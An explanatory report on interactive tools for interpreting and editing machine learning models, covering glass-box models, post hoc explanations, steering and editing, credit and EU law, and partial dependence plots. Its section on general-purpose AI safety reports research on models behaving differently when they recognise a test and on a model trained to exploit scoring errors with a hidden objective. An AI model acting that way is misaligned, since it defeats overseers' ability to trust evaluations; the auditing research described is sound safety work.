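# Interactive visualisation tools for interpreting and editing machine learning models

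## The basic ideas: models, views and interaction

Interactive visualisation tools for machine learning are programs that display a model and let a person work with it. Some only show what the model has learned. Others let the person change the inputs and see the new result, and a few let the person edit the model itself, for instance by dragging a curve. They all aim to improve interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives the outputs it does.

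### What a model computes

A machine learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the known outcomes of many past cases well. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Given the inputs of a new case, the model returns an output, such as a score, a probability or the next word of a text.

Take an invented bank that scores loan applications on two input variables: *d*, the percentage of an applicant's income that goes on existing debts, and *y*, the number of years in the current job. Training has produced this model:

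- A = max(0, *d* − 30)
- B = max(0, 5 − *y*)
- score = 2 − 0.1 × A − 0.4 × B

The parameters are 30, 5, 2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the bank lends when the score is zero or more. The "max" turns negative results into zero, so A measures how far debts exceed 30% of income, and B measures how far the applicant falls short of five years in the job. An applicant with debts at 40% of income and one year in the job has A = 10 and B = 4. The score is 2 − 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the bank refuses the loan.

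A and B are intermediate numbers that the model computes between its inputs and its output, afresh for each applicant. In a neural network such numbers are called activations, and the loan model is a neural network with two units. Large networks use similarly simple operations but may have billions of parameters, and nobody decided in advance what each unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They call a pattern inside the network a feature if it responds to some recognisable content. A feature is usually a direction across many activations and rarely a single unit.

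### Glass-box models and post hoc explanations

The loan model is a glass-box model because a person can follow its whole calculation with a pencil. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) gives linear regression, decision trees and generalised additive models (GAMs) as examples of glass-box models. The loan model has the form of a GAM, which adds up one separately learned contribution per input variable. Plotting −0.4 × B against years in the job gives the shape function for that variable, a line that climbs from −2 at zero years to 0 at five years and then stays flat. This line, the curve for debts and the constant 2 together make up the whole model.

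When a model is too large to follow, people usually rely on a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes such methods as approximating a model's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs. Some methods work only on certain classes of model. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, need a neural network or another model with gradients. Others, such as the widely used LIME, work on any model. LIME queries the model on a sample of data and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The result is typically a set of attributions, which are scores for how much each input variable contributed.

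In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how far post hoc explanations can stray from the model they approximate. They ran post hoc methods on a glass-box model, whose true ranking of input variables they could compute exactly. LIME's list of the ten strongest variables overlapped with the true ten by 0.45 (shared names divided by all distinct names), or about six right out of ten. LIME is designed to explain single predictions, so ranking variables over a whole dataset is a hard test for it, but giving it more samples did not help.

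The standard worry about glass-box models is accuracy, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cautions that their predictive performance may be insufficient. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found no such shortfall when they compared ten models at identifying which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not. On their main set of input variables, the glass-box model scored 0.843 and the best of the ten scored 0.844. This result applies to tables of survey answers and does not carry over to images or language.

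### Inspect, probe, steer, edit

Four verbs cover what a person can do to a model through a tool. The refused applicant can serve for all of them.

*Inspecting* a model means looking at its learned parameters, internal states or outputs without changing anything. For example, a loan officer can find the applicant's position on the two curves and see that the applicant lost 1.6 points for a short time in the job and 1 point for debts.

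*Probing* a model means changing an input or an internal state to learn how the model responds. The officer changes the years in the job from one to three. B falls to 2 and the score rises to 0.2, so two more years would have secured the loan. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents software for testing hypothetical cases like this one.

*Steering* a model means altering its internal state while it runs to change its output, without changing its stored parameters. Suppose the software caps B at 2 during the calculation. The score is again 0.2, and this time the bank lends. Once the cap is removed, an identical applicant scores −0.6.

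*Editing* a model means changing its stored parameters to make a lasting change in its behaviour. The officer replaces 0.4 with 0.2, and the applicant's score is again 0.2. But a second applicant, with debts at 47% and four years in the job, now gets a different answer too.

| Action | What changes | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Nothing | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Probe: enter three years for the first applicant | One input, as a trial | 0.2 in the trial | −0.1 |
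| Steer: hold B at 2 or below | An activation, while the model runs | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Edit: replace 0.4 with 0.2 | A stored parameter | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The edit was meant for one applicant, but it also changed another applicant's result from refusal to approval. Steering can affect other applicants too, because the cap on B applies to everyone with under three years in their job. That effect ends when the operator switches the steering off.

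Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions for language models in *From Weights to Activations*. Fine-tuning (further training) modifies the weights, which are the network's parameters, while prompting modifies the input and steering modifies the activations. They rate steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard. They also note that researchers first intervened on activations to study how networks work, and only later to control them. The same operation can therefore be a probe or steering, depending on whether the person wants to learn about the network or to use the altered output.

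Usage in the literature is looser. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) includes methods that rewrite parameters among its "steering methods", and some older papers use "steering" for any guidance a user gives. A technique can also involve both steering and editing. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering signal into changes to the weights, which makes the result an edit. It does this partly because software for running large models fast is designed for a fixed calculation and handles interruptions poorly.

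### The layers of a tool

A tool has five parts, any of which can fail while the others work: the model, a method that computes an explanation, a visual encoding that turns numbers into marks on a screen, a set of interactions, and a way to pass the user's actions back to the model.

The model may have learned the wrong thing. In the heart-attack study, two of the input variables, a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, may follow from the condition the model was supposed to detect. Removing them lowered the score of each of the ten models by about 0.05 on the ranking measure. An accurate picture of the original models would have shown that they used these variables, but recognising that the variables should not be there takes medical knowledge.

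The explanation method adds error when it estimates values instead of computing them exactly. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates attributions by sampling. Its agreement with the glass-box model's true ranking was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, where 1 is perfect agreement. A bar chart of the attributions looks equally precise in both cases. A displayed explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and this needs to be tested separately.

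The visual encoding can make even correct numbers misleading. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) call a chart a "mirage" if it seems to support a message that a closer look would undermine. In one of their examples, plotting total world energy use shows an apparent collapse in 2012, because many countries have no record for that year. Plotting averages shows a jump instead, because the remaining countries are heavy consumers. In another, life expectancy (up 4%) and energy use (up 30%) seem to rise in step because one of the two vertical axes starts at 55. Shape functions can mislead in a similar way if each curve is scaled to fill its own panel, since a curve spanning a twentieth of a point can then look as steep as one spanning two points.

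Users interact with a visualisation to choose which part of the model they see. Common interactions are selection, filtering and linked views, where marking cases in one chart highlights the same cases in all the others. In direct manipulation, the user acts on a displayed object, such as a point or a curve. Filtering is the riskiest of these, and McNutt and colleagues list two ways it can mislead. In cherry-picking, an overly narrow filter promotes a false conclusion. For example, a loan officer who looks only at refused applicants from one district may find an apparent rule that does not hold elsewhere. In a subtler error, filtering first on a less relevant variable hides the effect of a more relevant one.

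Most interactions change only the display. When one changes the model, the software has to translate a gesture into a change in the calculation, and some gestures are easier to translate than others. In the GAM editor GAM Changer, dragging a shape function simply replaces the old curve with the new one. Dragging is more ambiguous in ForceSPIRE, a text-analysis system that places similar documents close together. When an analyst drags two documents towards each other, the software treats them as more similar than before and adjusts the weights of the terms they contain. Many different adjustments would bring the two together, and the analyst may have had only one of them in mind. A record of changes helps here. Bin Tareaf and colleagues made each edit to their shape functions reversible and exported it to a log that other software can read.

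Faults in one layer can also affect another. McNutt and colleagues point out that missing data may be visible in a plot of individual points but not in a histogram, so the choice of chart can determine whether an earlier fault misleads viewers.

### Earlier accounts of the loop

The idea of a person and a model interacting in a loop through a visual interface predates today's language models. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) sorts the tools of its time by whether they support understanding, diagnosis or refinement. Understanding means seeing why a model behaves as it does. The paper's example is CNNVis, which groups the thousands of neurons in an image-recognition network into clusters so that an expert can view them. Diagnosis means finding out why training failed or fell short. Squares, a diagnostic tool, draws each case as a small box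 and stripes the ones the model got wrong. Refinement means improving the model using what the user has learned. In one system, a user picked 43 training images from a tree-shaped display, and the classifier trained on them reached 97.43% accuracy. This report counts that as an indirect edit, because the person chose the data and the training algorithm set the parameters.

Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017), in *What you see is what you can change*, described a human-centred process with five stages: editing the data, preparing it (by scaling or weighting, say), selecting and building the model, exploring it through the visual interface, and the human cycle of acting and judging the result. Users can intervene at any stage. The paper takes two terms for the difficulties users face from the design theorist Donald Norman: a "gulf of execution", when people do not know how to perform the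 action they want, and a "gulf of evaluation", when they cannot judge what the action did. The two are connected, because someone who misreads the display gives poor feedback, which makes the model worse. Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024), in *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, still draw the process as a loop with both gulfs, and recommend immediate visual feedback and actions that the user can undo.

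*explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019), the most formal of the older accounts, defines a *model state* as one configuration of a trained model, with a given set of parameters. An *explainer* takes one or more model states as input, applies an explanation method, and returns either an explanation or a *transition function*, f: MSₓ → MSᵧ, which takes the model from one state to another. In this scheme, inspecting and probing produce explanations, and an edit is a transition. Steering has no obvious place, because it changes the output without changing the parameters, and therefore without changing the model state.

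The team built the scheme into TensorBoard, a standard dashboard for developers of neural networks, and tested it with nine people: two novices, two model users and five developers. Each spent about an hour with a member of the team, thinking aloud while working on networks that recognise handwritten digits. All nine praised the system's overall usefulness and liked the feature for saving and annotating findings. Many wanted to combine understanding with diagnosis, which suggests that the boundary Liu and colleagues draw between the two is less clear in practice than in theory. Half found the system too complex for beginners. Several did not trust the explainers' output, though this worried the model users less than the developers and novices.

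The study had nine participants, all with university training and a member of the design team beside them. Such a study can reveal where an interface confuses people, but not show that it works. It also collected opinions without testing whether participants' beliefs about the network were correct. The prototype's refinement step was more limited than in the theory, offering written recommendations for the developer to follow. Some participants doubted that software could do refinement competently at the click of a button.

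Newer tools work with much larger models, and the loop has changed. *ConceptViz* (2025) helps people explore features that a sparse autoencoder has extracted from a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features. The steps in *ConceptViz* are identification, interpretation and validation, without the retraining that was the purpose of the 2017 loop.

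### Who uses the tools

Four kinds of people come up repeatedly in this literature, and each would want something different from the loan model. A model builder wants to know where the model fails and what would fix it. The loan officer, a domain expert, wants to know whether a score is consistent with lending experience and how to justify it to the customer. A researcher wants to know what a unit responds to and whether the output depends on it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, stress that only intervention can answer the second question, since a part of a network may be highly active and still have little effect on the output. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan and what would change the decision.

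These groups are convenient, but *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives good reasons not to rely on them. Sorting people by role puts doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a medical model, although they need different explanations. Sorting them from novice to expert ignores what they know from experience. The paper instead describes what a person knows (from formal study, using tools or life experience) separately from what the person needs. An auditor with little training in machine learning may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer.

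People affected by a model also ask about things that lie outside it. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and the other half a wristband that detects falls among older people. Each group included likely users, such as employment counsellors and care workers, and people the system would judge or monitor. Participants could ask whatever they liked before voting on whether to adopt the system. Their questions about what data it used and what mistakes it was likely to make were already in an earlier catalogue that came from AI developers and designers. The catalogue did not include their questions about the intention behind the system, who was responsible for it, what would follow from its use and how someone could misuse it.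 Participants who saw high risks asked more about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system operated. A tool that displays parameters and activations can help with questions about operation, but people have to put the other questions to the organisation using the system.

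## Why interpretability matters in applied machine learning

Loan officers, auditors and applicants want different things from a model, so no single argument for interpretability covers them all. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticises researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they mean. Some want grounds for trust, some want to learn about causes, and others want fair decisions. They also use "interpretable" for different properties. For example, a person can understand any one weight in a linear model with thousands of input variables but cannot work through the whole calculation. The six arguments below likewise involve different kinds of understanding and have to be judged separately.

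### Errors that accuracy tests miss

In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure that the heart-attack study also used, while logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77.

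A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe the cause more cautiously, as a suspicion that asthmatic patients received care earlier.

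The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network could then wrongly recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a visible negative weight that the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

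Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a GAM with ten extra terms for pairs of input variables, each of which can be shown as a heat map. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, effects that the original researchers had not noticed and that may have a similar cause. Experts can remove or redraw such terms, and physicians have since edited a pneumonia model in GAM Changer.

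The case supports this argument:

1. Developers usually test a model on cases from the same records that supplied its training cases.
2. A pattern can hold throughout those records because of a practice that the model's use would change.
3. A model that relies on the pattern will then pass the test and do harm in use.
4. A person who knows about the practice can recognise the pattern if the model displays it.
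5. Therefore, people who can see what a model has learned can catch harmful errors that the test misses.

The harm comes from confusing P(death | patient, usual care), which can be estimated from the records, with P(death | patient, sent home), which matters for the decision. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look right on any test set from those records, and correcting it will make its test score worse. In lecture slides called *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana imagines a model that was trained on a million patients and scores 0.95, and still calls it unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it.

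Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disagrees with the demand for interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Careful testing justified prescribing both drugs. London would likewise require evidence that a model works for a specific task, and would restrict its use to that task.

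This standard is stricter than the one the neural networks had met. A trial that compared patients' outcomes would measure the right probability, and it could expose the asthma error without anyone looking inside the model. But the trial would put its first patients at risk, and it would need enough asthmatic patients for the harm to show. London is right that understanding a model cannot replace a trial, but reading the curves beforehand takes little effort and suggests which groups to watch.

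Experts also do not always recognise harmful patterns. The 1990s project caught the pattern involving asthma but missed the one involving chest pain. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 input variables, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model.

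Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete specification of the problem. Software that sorts post by postal code needs no explanation because its mistakes have minor consequences. A system that prevents aircraft collisions needs none either, because engineers have studied and tested the problem thoroughly. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty in that engineers can quantify a sensor's error, but not an objective that nobody wrote down. The pneumonia project, for example, specified death in the existing records as its target and left out the risk of death if a patient were sent home.

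Specifying the problem better, for example by recording each patient's treatment and modelling its effect, would be a better repair than redrawing a curve. But somebody first has to notice that treatment was left out, and in this project a readable rule revealed it.

### Duties to give reasons

For a lender in the United States, the argument from law is short:

1. A lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific principal reasons.
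2. These must be the factors that actually counted against the applicant.
3. When a model makes the decision, those factors lie in its calculation.
4. Therefore, the lender must be able to extract them correctly.

The glass-box loan model makes it easy to explain a refusal. The notice can list the applicant's short time in the job first and their debts second, in order of how many points each took off the score.

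The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied it to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, which removed an interpretation but left the statute and the regulation in place. In a later circular on lenders that use AI with the bureau's sample forms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the bureau concluded that ticking the nearest reason on a form is not enough if the true reason is different.

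The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties on "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess a person's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. The requirements below follow the European Commission's online edition of *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, which includes the amendment.

| Provision | Requirement | Starting date |
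|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Providers design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 14, human oversight | Overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The same two dates |
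| Article 86, explanation | An organisation that bases a decision on a listed system explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has given people a right to explanations of certain high-risk decisions since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) agrees that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and lists the exceptions. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how anyone could rely on the right in the meantime.

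Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An organisation that edits an old model may therefore have to determine whether the edit counts as a significant change.

None of these provisions requires a glass-box model. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help. A bank that buys its model can also require the supplier by contract to provide reasons. The law allows post hoc explanations, and the dispute is over whether they are good enough.

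Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong for one applicant in ten, a reader cannot tell whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones. Rudin recommends training a glass-box model from the start, and argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful variables. The pneumonia and heart-attack results support the claim about accuracy.

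*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still help clinicians anticipate a system's behaviour and justify their decisions. This defence is reasonable for image-reading systems, where a glass-box model of equal accuracy may not exist. It is weak for loan refusals, because the data are tabular and the applicant is owed the true reason. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. An applicant who is given the wrong reason will challenge that reason instead of the actual basis for the refusal.

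### Knowledge that the data lack

1. Experts know facts that the records omit, including how the records came about.
2. They can compare these facts with a model only if its parts correspond to things they recognise.
3. Therefore, an interpretable model lets its builders use knowledge that training could not supply.

In the pneumonia data, the model's heart-rate curve showed high risk at both ends but did not distinguish between patients in the middle. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that nobody had a value between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for any rate they considered normal. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. A clinician could foresee that this pattern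 would stop working if a hospital began testing everyone, but training the model could not reveal it.

Experts can also make a model worse. For the original project, medical experts had divided continuous variables into ranges that made clinical sense, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw values, its score on the ranking measure fell by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression. In this case the experts' knowledge of hospital practice was more useful than their judgement of where risk rises.

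Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and wrote that the value of explainable AI methods "still needs to be proven in practice". The pneumonia findings came from researchers who were studying a model closely, and busy clinical staff may not read the curves with the same care.

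### Fairness between groups

1. A model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input variable, because other variables correlate with it.
2. Correcting this requires knowing which variables produce the difference.
3. Therefore, fairness requires some understanding of how the model works.

An auditor can detect that a model disadvantages a group without interpreting the model, by comparing approval or error rates between groups, provided the auditor knows who belongs to which group. The new Article 4a of the amended AI Act makes this easier by letting organisations process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. It extends this permission beyond the providers of high-risk systems.

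Under an "effects test", a neutral lending policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test from Regulation B, a federal lending rule, effective 21 July 2026, and that courts may not accept the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that the test remains in state laws and in the Fair Housing Act, which covers many home loans. The change therefore matters most for products such as credit cards and personal loans, where a federal case will probably depend less on group statistics and more on what the lender's model used and why.

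Interpretability is most useful for finding the cause of a known gap in outcomes between groups. Suppose a bank refuses far more applicants in their early twenties than older ones. The model's shape function for years in the job shows a likely cause, a penalty for short tenure, since few people of that age have spent five years with one employer. The bank then has to decide whether the penalty reflects a real difference in repayment.

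Deleting the variable and retraining may not close the gap. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated variable changes the remaining curves, so another variable can take over part of its effect. Repairs can also be unfair. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit aimed at elderly patients, which affects women more than men because women live longer.

### Scientific discovery

1. Some models outperform human experts.
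2. Such a model may rely on patterns that the experts do not know.
3. Therefore, people who can extract those patterns may learn something new.

Kadem and Zheng list discovery among the main reasons for studying the inside of neural networks. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in chess. They looked for unfamiliar ideas in the activations of AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is small, but the experiment measured learning instead of relying on the players' opinions.

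Medical records are harder to learn from than chess positions because nobody can replay a patient's illness. The pneumonia model's curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may occur because retirement changes people's activity or health insurance, and the second because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that the second jump may be an artefact, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. Researchers can use the model to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, because it works from correlations.

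Using expert knowledge can also conflict with making discoveries. Doctors were right to distrust the asthma curve, which contradicted what they knew, but a real discovery might contradict it too. An expert who redraws every surprising curve will remove discoveries along with errors, so experts should investigate such curves before editing them.

### Safety of general-purpose AI

1. People use language models for tasks that their developers never listed, so no set of tests covers every use.
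2. A model may also behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use.
3. Its activations may contain signs of this that its outputs do not.
4. Therefore, examining the inside of a model can reveal dangers that testing misses.

The *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) reports evidence for the second point. Researchers found patterns inside the model associated with recognising a situation as a test. When they suppressed these patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, so the ordinary tests had probably underestimated misbehaviour somewhat.

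In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result does not show how much examining the internals helped.

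Finding no problems in such an examination is weak evidence that a model is safe. Kadem and Zheng point out that networks contain many redundant parts. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Neel Nanda (2025), who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither internal examination nor behavioural testing can give high confidence by itself. Nanda still recommends internal examination as one of several safeguards, since it may fail in different cases from the others. This claim is better supported than the stronger one that the argument above seems to imply.

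### Which reasons need an interactive tool

A static document can satisfy most duties to give reasons. A refusal notice is a letter, and Article 13 requires written instructions. Human oversight under Article 14 does need a live interface, because the overseer must be able to override or stop the system, although pressing a stop button doesn't require understanding the model. Scientific discovery needs interaction during the search, but the finding belongs in a fixed report with the data that others need to check it.

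When a model is too large to fit on a few pages, finding its hidden errors requires an interactive tool. Caruana and colleagues had room to print only 28 of the pneumonia model's 56 terms, and even then had to drop some axis labels. They would have preferred a scrollable list that also showed how many patients each part of a curve was based on. For the readmission model, the useful view was a list of contributions re-sorted for each patient, and the test data alone covered 100,823 patients.

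Experts need interactive tools to apply their knowledge because they have to change the model and see what else the change affects. Safety researchers need them because recorded activations do not show what would happen if one activation were different. In fairness work, a printed table can reveal a gap between groups, but finding a fix that does not harm someone else takes repeated trials.

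## Inspecting and probing a model through its inputs and outputs

A bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier may never see the parameters, but it can still send the model made-up applicants and look at the scores. Much interpretability software works the same way, so it can examine a neural network without access to its parameters. Additive models are a good starting point because their curves show the whole calculation, which makes them a standard for judging charts of other models.

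### Reading an additive model

A GAM has the form

g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are the input variables, f1 to fk are their shape functions, b0 is a constant called the intercept, and y is the prediction. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions can be added. If the model predicts a price, g usually leaves it unchanged. If it predicts a probability, g is usually the log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because a sum of shape functions could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

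Suppose a GAM that predicts deaths from pneumonia has an intercept of −2.0. For one patient, the curve for age adds 0.5 and the term for asthma subtracts 0.3, the misleading effect from the pneumonia records. The sum is −1.8, which converts to a risk of death of 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or 14.2%. A reader can check this prediction by reading the two values off a chart.

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built an interface for such models in order to study how professional data scientists interpret them. They first asked nine machine learning researchers and practitioners what a person should be able to ask a model. The answers came down to six requests:

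- explain one prediction
- compare several predictions
- try out a change
- find similar cases
- find the regions where the model is unreliable
- rank the input variables by importance

Gamut has three linked views for answering these questions. The first plots the model's shape functions as curves, each above a histogram of how many cases fall in each part of its range. The second is a waterfall chart that adds up the contributions to a single prediction, largest first. The third is a table of the data. Pointing at a row draws that case's waterfall chart next to the selected case's chart and marks its position on every curve. With a model of house prices, for example, a user can find two houses with nearly equal predicted prices, $190,606 and $188,620, for different reasons. A quality rating of 8 adds $22,295 to the first price, while a rating of 6 takes $14,340 off the second. A switch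 puts all the curves on the same vertical scale so that a trivial effect does not look steep.

The team invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at a large technology company, received 33 replies and selected 12 people. Half of them had only a year's experience of machine learning. In 90-minute sessions, all 12 explored two models and were able to answer about ten prepared questions on each.

Participants used the explanations to check the model and also kept forming hypotheses about the data. Several said that in their own work they build models mainly to learn what a large dataset contains. Nearly all described using explanations to tell colleagues which variables matter before a model goes into use, and those who build models also used explanations to decide what to improve. Beginners leaned towards the waterfall charts and more experienced people towards the curves, while the most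 expert moved freely between the two. One participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a waterfall chart added up to a sizeable part of the prediction. Someone looking only at the top few variables, as is common, would have missed them. Participants were also quick to rationalise what they saw without asking whether it was correct.

Hohman and colleagues report that participants could not imagine answering the questions without interaction. This is weak evidence for interactivity because they had just spent over an hour with an interactive tool and had no static charts to compare it with. The datasets were also small, with 261 to 1,599 rows. One participant, who had a doctorate in statistics, worried about what happens when input variables are correlated. This concern matters even more for models that are not additive.

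### Partial dependence and individual curves

A random forest or a neural network has no shape functions to draw. The usual substitute is a partial dependence curve, which *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates with age:

1. Take a copy of the dataset and set everybody's age to 20, leaving the other variables as they are.
2. Run the model on all the altered records and average the predictions. This gives one point on the curve.
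3. Do the same for 30, 40 and so on up to 80, and join the points.

To draw an individual curve, the software varies one input for one person, such as age, and plots each prediction. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that the partial dependence curve is the average of all the individual curves. This average can hide differences between people. If a higher dose of a drug raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half, the partial dependence curve is flat and the drug appears to have no effect. Plotting the individual curves reveals the two groups.

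This cannot happen in a GAM, because changing one variable shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. On that scale, the individual curves are parallel and their average is the shape function moved up or down.

Correlated variables cause a more serious problem. In an invented example, a model predicts an applicant's risk of defaulting on a loan from age and years of work experience. The predicted risk is 10%, plus 2 percentage points for each year of experience beyond what the applicant could have gained since age 15. The dataset's three applicants all started work at 20, so the model gives each a risk of 10%. The table shows what happens when the software computes partial dependence on age.

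| Applicant | Age set to 25 | Age set to 45 | Age set to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 5 years of experience | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Aged 45, 25 years of experience | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Aged 65, 45 years of experience | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Average (the curve) | 43% | 20% | 10% |

The model treats all three applicants alike, but the curve falls steeply from 43% to 10%, so a reader would conclude that the model penalises the young. The slope comes from people who cannot exist, such as a 25-year-old with 45 years of experience. The model really would return 80% for that record, so the curve is calculated correctly, but it is misleading about the applicants. A histogram of ages under the chart, like Gamut's, would not reveal the problem, because 25-year-olds do exist and only the combination of age and experience is impossible.

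Individual curves have the same weakness, as the second and third rows of the table show. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from atmospheric spectra. A very high reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only where carbon dioxide dominates, and then the readings on either side are high too. Raising only that reading produces a spectrum that no atmosphere could have, and the model's response to it is unstable.

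*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects instead. The software divides the age range into short intervals. For the people whose real age falls in each interval, it computes how much the prediction changes between the bottom and the top of the interval, then averages the changes. The plotted line is the running total of these averages from the youngest interval to the oldest. In the loan example, changing any applicant's age by two years in either direction leaves the prediction at 10%, so the line is correctly flat for these applicants. Someone worried about typing errors on application forms might still prefer the partial dependence curve, because it shows how the model treats the kind of record a mistyped age would produce.

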